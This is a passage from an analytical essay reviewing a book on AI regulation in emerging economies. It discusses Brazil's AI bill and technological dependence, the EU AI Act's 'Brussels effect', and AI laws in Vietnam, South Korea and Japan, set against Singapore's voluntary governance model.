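Joyce Souza, Rodolfo Avelino and Sérgio Amadeu da Silveira wrote the other chapter, "Artificial intelligence: dependency, coloniality and technological subordination in Brazil". "Dependency" recalls a Latin American school of economics which held that poor countries stay poor because they export raw materials and import finished goods. "Coloniality" means the survival of colonial hierarchies after independence. For AI, the argument would be that Brazilians supply data and then pay for the services foreign companies build with it.

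Other authors give figures that fit this diagnosis. Latinoamérica21's *Brazil on the Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Déjà Vu Roller Coaster* notes that Brazil makes no chips of its own and has too few submarine cables, while Elon Musk's Starlink provides satellite internet in 90% of the cities of the Legal Amazon, Brazil's official Amazon region. Archegas and Fernandes (2025), in *Democracia movida a dados*, cite a 2024 United Nations report that none of the 100 leading computing clusters able to train large AI models was in a developing country. According to the same report, training a large language model for three months would cost a company in the Global South about $70 million.

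If dependence is the main problem, a law on how people may use AI will not solve it, because the chips and models would remain under foreign control even if everyone complied. Brazil would also need industrial policy, which has been slow too. A provisional measure with incentives for data centres expired without a Senate vote, and the government had to introduce a replacement bill. Data centres are also only a partial answer, since a foreign company can own one in Brazil.

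### Brazil's AI bill as a test

The jurists' draft became the basis of Bill 2338/2023, which the Senate approved in December 2024. Its risk-based structure comes from the EU's AI Act. The bill would ban systems that pose excessive risk and require algorithmic impact assessments, supervised by a regulator, for high-risk systems.

But the drafters went further than the Act on some counts. Archegas and Fernandes report a comparison by the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro, which counted 68 obligations in the Senate's version and 43 in the EU's law. The institute also estimated that up to 35% of AI systems in Brazil could be high-risk, against an expected 10 to 18% in the EU. The high-risk class would include 54% of the strategic projects in the government's own AI plan. These numbers are a rough guide at best, because one obligation can cost far more to meet than another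 and the share of high-risk systems depends on how regulators interpret the categories.

*Exploring Democratic AI Governance* examines how legislative frameworks in the EU, Brazil and Canada support public participation and deliberation. It finds that all three emphasise AI ethics and introduce a range of regulatory instruments. However, *Anthropology of Algorithmic Regulation* traces continuing disputes in Brazil over what the borrowed terms "risk", "rights" and "participation" should mean in the country's AI bill.

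Two groups of critics base their arguments on conditions in Brazil but reach nearly opposite conclusions. Archegas and Fernandes draw on "technodiversity", the philosopher Yuk Hui's idea that technology grows out of particular cultures and histories. They think the bill could overburden local developers, and they prefer open data, shared models and common infrastructure. They cite the state of Goiás, which passed a law in 2025 that promotes applied research, training and local AI.

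Figueira and colleagues draw on Black and Indigenous Brazilian thinkers, including Lélia Gonzalez and Ailton Krenak, to argue that principles from bodies such as the OECD overlook the legacy of slavery and the killing of Indigenous people. Brazil received about 5 million enslaved Africans, 40% of all those shipped to the Americas. They also use researcher Tarcízio Silva's idea of a "double opacity", in which people deny both that racism exists and that technology is political. A developer who denies both will see no reason to check a facial recognition system for racial bias.

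Yet Figueira and colleagues want fundamental rights, impact assessments and strong obligations before a system goes into use, all of which are familiar from EU regulation. They object to imported principles and self-regulation, not to strict law. Even if Brazil needs rules suited to Brazil, those rules could be lighter or heavier than Europe's.

The two diagnoses in the Companion also support different views on who should regulate. The Inter-American Dialogue's *Q&A with Natalia Paiva* describes a choice between a model centred on the independent data protection authority and one that gives the executive a stronger role. An independent authority offers predictability and fits the data protection agreement that Brazil reached with the EU in January 2026. A stronger executive could coordinate AI policy with industrial and sovereignty goals, at some political risk. Someone worried mainly about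 technological subordination has reason to want that coordination, while someone who has watched a government undermine democratic checks has reason to fear it.

Paiva also doubts whether the authority's staff, budget and expertise will keep pace with its growing duties. Prasad's objection about capacity therefore applies even to a country that has such an authority.

The bill was still before the Chamber of Deputies in early 2026, the latest date for which its position is clear. The government had made it a priority, and Paiva counted it among the technology bills with a realistic chance of passing. But legislators disagreed about the regulator and payment for copyrighted works used to train AI, and she expected the election campaign to leave less time for votes in the second half of the year.

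Courts have filled part of the gap. The Superior Electoral Court has banned deepfakes in campaigns, required labels on AI-generated content and restricted political bots. Keller has continued to study this work. In the Weizenbaum Institute's *Electoral Oversight and the Realities of Digital Campaigning* (2026), she discusses a paper on how the court handled platforms in the 2024 local elections. Tech Policy Press' *Brazil Is Preparing for Its First Real AI Election* warns that the court's resolutions place a disproportionate burden on it, since it must also run elections and judge cases. The rules also apply only to elections, so they don't help someone who is refused a loan by an AI system.

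Brazil's politics have changed since Keller and Magalhães wrote. According to I-CONnect's *Brazil in the V-Dem Democracy Report 2026*, the V-Dem report classes Brazil as a "U-turn" democratisation, a country that has begun to reverse a recent slide towards autocracy. The recovery is partial, so the case for an independent regulator remains.

A regional approach might give Brazil and its neighbours more bargaining power. Armando Guio Español, María Antonia Carvajal, Elena Tamayo Uribe and María Isabel Mejía wrote the Companion's chapter on the importance and challenges of a regulatory agenda for Latin America. The Essex Artificial Intelligence Policy Observatory for the World of Work says the global debate still overlooks the region despite its growing part in AI value chains. But Latin America, like Asia, has no body with the EU's power to legislate for its members. A shared agenda would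 still depend on national parliaments, and Brazil's experience suggests that they can be slow.

### The choice of cases

The Companion's cases are not a systematic sample. Brazil has two chapters and India has none, and the coverage of Africa deals with an ethical tradition rather than any country's law or institutions. Russia and Brazil differ in their politics, technology industries and relations with the West, so a reader who compares them cannot tell which difference explains why their rules diverged.

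The label "emerging economies" makes this harder, because it covers countries with very different abilities. In *The Differentiated Global South*, Cai and Guan (2026) divide the Global South into types by AI capability, using Pacific and Caribbean island states to illustrate one type. A small island state and Brazil both import AI, but only Brazil has a market large enough that a foreign supplier would mind losing it. If the editors had organised the book by capability, they could have tested whether their advice suits both.

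The editors' focus on foreign domination also fits some cases better than others. In Russia, local companies and a protectionist government produced rules that leave citizens exposed. In Brazil, a main threat to democratic checks came from within the country. A government that wants to silence foreign platforms can use the language of techno-colonialism, which does not distinguish rules that protect users from rules that protect the government from its critics.

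The book has had little visible response, and academic reviews are hard to find. Northumbria University's page for the chapter by Sarma and colleagues lists one citation in Scopus, a database of academic literature. Erasmus University Rotterdam counts 215 downloads of the chapter by Li and colleagues. These counts are incomplete. Most of the book is behind a paywall, which probably limits the response by shutting out many readers in the countries the book is about.

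## The EU's AI Act as a model for other countries, 2021 to 2026

In 2021 Findlay asked the European Commission's adviser whether the AI Act could serve as best practice worldwide. The Companion's opening chapter, by Li and colleagues, is about the influence the Act will have on emerging economies, whether or not it is best practice. They ask in the title whether this will be "a new case for the 'Brussels effect'".

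The Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules beyond the EU, takes two forms. In the de facto form, firms apply EU rules worldwide because one version of a product is cheaper to run than two. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, gives the example of Apple and Google, which adopted GDPR standards for their global markets. In the de jure form, other states write similar laws, as Brazil did with its 2020 data protection law.

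The GDPR gives other governments a stronger reason to copy it than the AI Act does. The GDPR restricts the transfer of personal data to a foreign country unless the Commission finds that country's protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. A government with a weaker law therefore puts its own companies at a disadvantage, and Japan accepted supplementary rules to win the Commission's approval. The AI Act has no such test of a country's laws. A foreign firm that sells a high-risk system in Europe must make that system comply whether or not its own country has copied the Act.

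### A forecast from 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, made a detailed forecast while the Act was still a draft. They thought both forms of the effect were likely for parts of it. The de facto form would depend on five conditions:

- The EU market is large, and multinational firms already serve it.
- EU rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
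- The EU has the expertise to write and enforce workable rules.
- Buyers and sellers stay in the market even if compliance makes products dearer or less capable.
- Keeping a separate version for Europe is expensive.

The last condition varies most between products. If compliance changes something early in development, such as the training data, a firm that wants two versions has to maintain two systems from then on. If it only requires an on-screen notice, keeping two versions costs little. Siegmann and Anderljung expected worldwide compliance for medical devices and some systems that manage workers, but less for credit scoring and government systems, whose markets are more regional. Alex Engler, in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, also expected effects abroad but thought the Brussels effect would be limited.

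The de facto forecast has not been properly tested, because the EU has delayed the rules it depends on. Companies are unlikely to sell EU-compliant hiring systems in Indonesia, for example, before they have to build them for the EU. Crum reported in 2025 that the Commission was considering a pause, under pressure from the US government and from European companies and politicians. In July 2026 an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

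The early evidence is mixed. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a 2026 opinion article in The Brussels Times, describes an analysis of almost 3,000 companies' disclosures. Nearly half of the companies that cite the Act have their headquarters outside the EU, more of them in the United States than in any other country. But a company can cite a law without changing its products, and many of these firms presumably sell in Europe and have to deal with the Act there anyway. Some AI developers have also delayed or limited their services in the EU, which suggests that they can treat Europe as a separate market, at least for a time.

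Crum expects separate versions of AI products for different markets to be common. Social networks and other internet platforms are hard to split by region, but a carmaker or software firm can adapt an AI product to each market. Mok adds in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* that many governments now want models trained on their own languages and cultures. These arguments are stronger for finished applications than for the large models they run on, which few firms can afford to build twice.

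### Three objections to copying the Act

The first objection, which extends Prasad's 2020 point about missing regulators, is that the Act relies on institutions many states lack. Almada (2025) notes in *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective* that the Act's 113 articles and 13 annexes set abstract requirements and leave others to make them usable. If a country copies the rule that high-risk systems must be accurate, a standards body must work out what accuracy means for a system that scores loan applicants, a regulator must be able to check the lender's figures, and a court must be able to hear appeals. The EU has European standards organisations, market surveillance authorities in 27 member states and a central AI Office, but copying the Act's text does not create equivalents elsewhere.

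Experience with data protection supports this objection. Bhatti (2026) reports in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* that Kenya's data protection authority had a resource gap of 76%. Cape Verde's authority issued more than 1,300 authorisations for international data transfers in 2022 but no fines. Egypt passed a data protection law in 2020 but had not set up an authority two years later. AI regulators need rarer skills than data protection authorities do, so the problem is likely to be worse for AI.

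Almada writes that a state without experts can partly make up for the lack by copying the EU's approach and benefiting from the work of European regulators and standards bodies. This helps with a medical device already checked for sale in Europe, but much less with a welfare system that a local contractor builds for one ministry, because no European regulator will examine it.

A second objection is that the Act contains compromises made for European reasons. The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it power, and much of that power concerns the single market. The Commission therefore treated AI as a product with safety requirements, although its expert group had recommended an approach based on principles and rights. The rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, were another compromise, because France and Germany did not want to stifle local start-ups.

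Almada repeats an argument that he and Radu made in 2024, that these compromises left gaps in the protection of fundamental rights and that countries that copy the Act may reproduce them. Product safety law works best for harms whose likelihood and severity can be estimated, such as injury from a faulty device. It works less well for harms such as the slow effect of constant monitoring on people's willingness to protest. A national parliament usually has wider powers than the EU and does not need to protect rights through a product law.

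This is a good argument against copying the whole Act, but few states do that. Crum expects governments to watch one another and borrow selectively, a process known as experimentalist governance. Brazil's bill, for example, keeps the EU's risk levels but puts more weight on individual rights.

The third objection, which Bhatti presses hardest, is cost. Writing for ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, she calls the export of EU rules "regulatory imperialism". She argues that compliance takes money from innovation, that small firms bear the heaviest burden, and that established Western companies gain. After Brazil adopted its GDPR-style law, the number of Western firms selling privacy technology there rose from none to 17 in 2021, compared with four domestic firms.

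Most of her figures are about data protection, and some do not support her conclusion. She cites a study that found data restrictions had cut South Africa's output by 9.1% between 2013 and 2018, but the GDPR applied only from May 2018, so it can explain little of that fall. Her figures for lost profits and higher data costs come from European firms. She complains that Brazil adopted similar rules without getting the Commission's approval for data transfers, but Brazil received that approval in January 2026, the month her report appeared.

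The cost objection is still plausible for AI. A large supplier can spread the cost of documents and tests over millions of customers, while a start-up in Nairobi may have only ten customers. But large suppliers also benefit from light rules. In a country that imports most of its AI, many of the duties that a strict law imposes on providers would fall on foreign firms, which would be among those that gain most if the government dropped those duties. The Brussels Times article makes the related point that the people who bear the harms of AI often have the least power to contest them.

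Delay can also harm people. A government that drafts its own law from scratch may take years, and until it finishes, a person wrongly refused a loan by an AI system has only general law to rely on. A borrowed rule could help her sooner, provided that someone enforces it. The first objection is therefore more serious than the other two, because a country can rewrite a compromise or subsidise a small firm more easily than it can create a competent regulator.

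### What Vietnam borrowed

Vietnam's AI law shows how selective borrowing works. The government's news portal published an English translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The law covers Vietnamese and foreign organisations but exempts AI used solely for defence, security and cryptography. Much of its structure resembles the EU's:

- It separates providers, who put a system into use under their own name, from deployers, who use it in their work.
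- It sorts systems into high, medium and low risk. Medium risk covers those that may confuse or manipulate people who do not realise they are dealing with AI.
- Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control data quality, keep records and allow for human oversight. The system must pass a conformity assessment before use.
- People must be able to tell when they are interacting with AI, and realistic fakes need labels.

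Like the EU, Vietnam forbids harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable groups. It does not specifically forbid social scoring or live facial recognition by police, the two banned uses in the EU's original proposal that most directly limit the state. It adds a ban on false content that could seriously harm national security or public order. A government could use such a ban against critics as well as fraudsters.

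Vietnam also wrote industrial policy into the law. The state is to fund computing capacity and models in Vietnamese and minority languages, and important applications in essential sectors must run on national infrastructure. These provisions address the dependence on foreign technology that the Companion's editors call techno-colonialism, which copying the EU's Act would not have addressed. Small firms and start-ups can get help paying for conformity assessment, as well as free document templates and self-assessment tools. If the funding arrives, this support would directly address Bhatti's objection.

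The law's compensation rules go further than those in the EU's Act. If a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules, the deployer must normally pay the victim and can then seek the money from the provider or developer. The victim therefore doesn't have to prove which company made the mistake. But the deployer, often a local hospital or bank, may struggle to recover the money from a supplier abroad.

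Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026. Systems already in use have 12 months to comply, or 18 months in healthcare, education and finance. Both deadlines fall before the EU's high-risk duties begin, so Vietnam will have little European practice to learn from when it enforces an idea taken from the EU. The law's strictness will depend on the administrative penalties the government must set and the list of high-risk systems the prime minister must issue. The lead regulator is the Ministry of Science and Technology, not an independent authority.

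### South Korea and Japan

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. For "high-impact" AI in fields such as healthcare, energy, hiring and lending, firms must manage risks, provide human oversight and tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI. Firms must also label AI-generated content. The law bans no uses. Its maximum fine is 30 million won (about US$20,000), compared with €35 million in the EU. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

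Japan borrowed much less. Its 2025 law mainly promotes AI research and use. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate harmful cases and give advice, but the law has no risk levels or penalties.

| | Scope | Main duties | Penalties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI systems and general-purpose models | Bans, checks on high-risk systems, transparency | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | In force August 2024; high-risk duties December 2027 and August 2028 |
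| South Korea | AI affecting its market or users, except defence and security | Risk management for high-impact AI, notices, labels | Up to 30 million won | January 2026 |
| Japan | AI research, development and use | Cooperation with government policy | None | Fully in force September 2025 |
| Vietnam | AI activities in Vietnam, except defence and security | Bans, checks on high-risk systems, transparency | Administrative or criminal; government to set the administrative ones | March 2026; older systems in 2027 |
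| ASEAN guide | Organisations using AI in the region | Voluntary good practice | None | February 2024 |
| Singapore's frameworks | Mainly private organisations | Voluntary good practice and testing | None, though existing laws apply | From 2019 |

These laws partly support Siegmann and Anderljung's de jure forecast. They expected imitation above all from countries with close trade ties to the EU, and Vietnam's and South Korea's laws resemble the AI Act in places. Japan is a counterexample, because it trades heavily with Europe and accepted extra data rules to satisfy the GDPR, yet chose an AI law without sanctions. This fits the difference between the two EU laws, since copying the AI Act would not have helped Japan secure data transfers.

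A country's AI law can resemble the EU's Act without being based on it. Vietnam's definition of an AI system is close to the EU's, but the EU's closely follows the OECD's, so Vietnam could have taken it from either. Risk levels are even weaker evidence of EU influence because many fields of safety law use them. The combination of provider and deployer roles, conformity assessments and transparency duties is harder to explain as coincidence. Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* says that Vietnam lifted many of its concepts from the EU's Act. The EU's influence on South Korea is less clear. Issues in Science and Technology's *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?* says the country followed the EU in adopting a single law focused on high-risk uses, whereas Network Law Review's *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* says there are signs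 of only limited EU influence on AI rules abroad. Drafting records or interviews with officials would be better evidence than another comparison of texts.

### Singapore as a rival model

Southeast Asia also has a model within the region, in Singapore. In *Governing intelligence*, Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025) trace Singapore's approach and find its influence in ASEAN's 2024 guide. The textual evidence for this is strong, since the guide organises its advice under the same four headings as Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework: internal governance, human involvement in decisions, management of operations, and communication with the people affected.

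Allen and his co-authors call Singapore's approach "quasi-regulation", meaning that the government presses companies to behave in a certain way without making formal rules. Under the framework, first issued in 2019, a company should decide how much human control a system needs by considering how likely and how severe the harm would be. Since 2022, a testing toolkit called AI Verify has let companies check their systems and show the results to others. It sets no ethical standards of its own and is meant to fit several frameworks, including the EU's. The financial regulator published separate principles for banks, and a consortium of 31 financial institutions worked on tools to apply them.

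Existing laws still apply to AI in Singapore. In *Assurance as Infrastructure*, Lim stresses that the country already has many enforceable rules for particular fields. People injured by an AI system can sue under general law, and the data protection act limits what companies may do with personal data.

Allen and colleagues explain Singapore's soft approach partly by its position as a small country that imports much of its technology. The approach helps it avoid conflict with the different rules of the United States, China and the EU. They also mention public trust, though the survey they cite on the use of generative AI had only 210 respondents. The government's ability to legislate quickly if companies misbehave is more important, because it gives firms good reason to follow voluntary advice that could soon become compulsory.

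Singapore's model is therefore also hard to export. Its guidance is short and easy to copy, which appeals to governments with few experts. But without a capable state to support it, the guidance may amount to little more than the unenforceable principles that Papyshev and Yarime found in Russia. Allen and colleagues warn that countries adopting parts of the model must allow for differences in their societies and institutions. They also ask whether voluntary compliance will be enough even in Singapore as generative AI spreads, and suggest stronger accountability. *A Difficult Act to Maintain*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, similarly suggests that particular sectors may need firmer rules.

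### The centre's later comparisons

The centre's researchers have also become more wary of contrasting Asia with Europe. In the abstract of *Juxtaposing approaches to risk-based AI governance in different ‘rights’ contexts* (2025), Loo and Findlay reject the "simplistic dichotomies" that such comparisons often produce. They argue that Singapore and the EU both favour new technology for the sake of growth and both want social improvement. The two differ subtly in how they understand risk. Loo and Findlay prefer neither approach and recommend studying how AI works in particular communities.

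This is a change of emphasis for Findlay, who had stressed the differences in 2020. It also fits poorly with Loo's paper with Allen, in which they see a "communitarian" ethos in Singapore's policies, though they admit that claims about Asian values often remain vague. The evidence better supports the newer comparison, because Singapore's framework and the EU's Act share many principles, including transparency, fairness and human oversight, and differ mainly in whether anyone can enforce them.

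On 25 March 2026, the Centre for Digital Law held a closed-door roundtable on regional policy with the Tech for Good Institute, a non-profit that studies technology policy in Southeast Asia. The institute's summary, *Tech Governance in Southeast Asia* (2026), does not attribute views to individual participants, so its conclusions are not necessarily those of the centre's researchers. Participants thought legislation could show political commitment and help agencies coordinate, but worried that AI laws could overreach or quickly become outdated. They favoured adaptable laws backed by technical standards and training.

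Standards could help companies work across borders while national laws still differ, but unlike Vietnam's law, they do not give an injured person a right to compensation. The choice of participants may help explain the emphasis on standards. They included Singaporean officials, academics, and staff from Amazon, OpenAI, TikTok and industry associations. No trade union or consumer group took part, and none had been on the panels of 2020 and 2021 either.

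The roundtable also looked ahead to 2027, when Singapore will chair ASEAN. It proposed cross-border pilot projects and joint regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under supervision. Singapore's newest contribution, announced in January 2026, is a framework for AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. Other ASEAN members could adopt the framework as guidance while keeping different laws, but a Vietnamese company would still have binding duties that its Singaporean competitor does not face at home.
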